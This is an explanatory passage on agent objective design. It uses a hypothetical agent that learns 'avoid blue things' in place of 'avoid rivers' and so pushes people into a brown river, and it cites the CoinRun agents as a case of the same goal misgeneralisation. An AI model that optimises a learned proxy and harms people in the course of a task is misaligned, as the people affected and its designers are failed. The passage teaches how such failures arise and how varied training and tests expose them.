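If the agent supplies the model, it has to translate the instruction into its own terms. It may find no equivalent, in which case the instruction has no effect and barging scores 10 as before. Or it may treat "path clear" as the nearest equivalent and hold that at "no", in which case barging and asking both score 0 and the agent takes the long way. The designer chose the variable to avoid both results.

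If the designer calculates the score and uses it in training, the agent does not need a variable for the river, because it only has to learn which actions score well. Suppose it can see colours and every river in training is blue. An agent that learns never to push people towards anything blue will score just as well as one that learns never to push them into rivers. Beside a muddy brown river, the first agent will push people in, because it treats the water as dry ground.

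Training with rivers of many colours would help, just as putting coins in many places helped the CoinRun agents. The designer could also test a finished agent by changing the colour of the water and seeing whether it still asks. The designer can do either only after thinking of colour as a variable.
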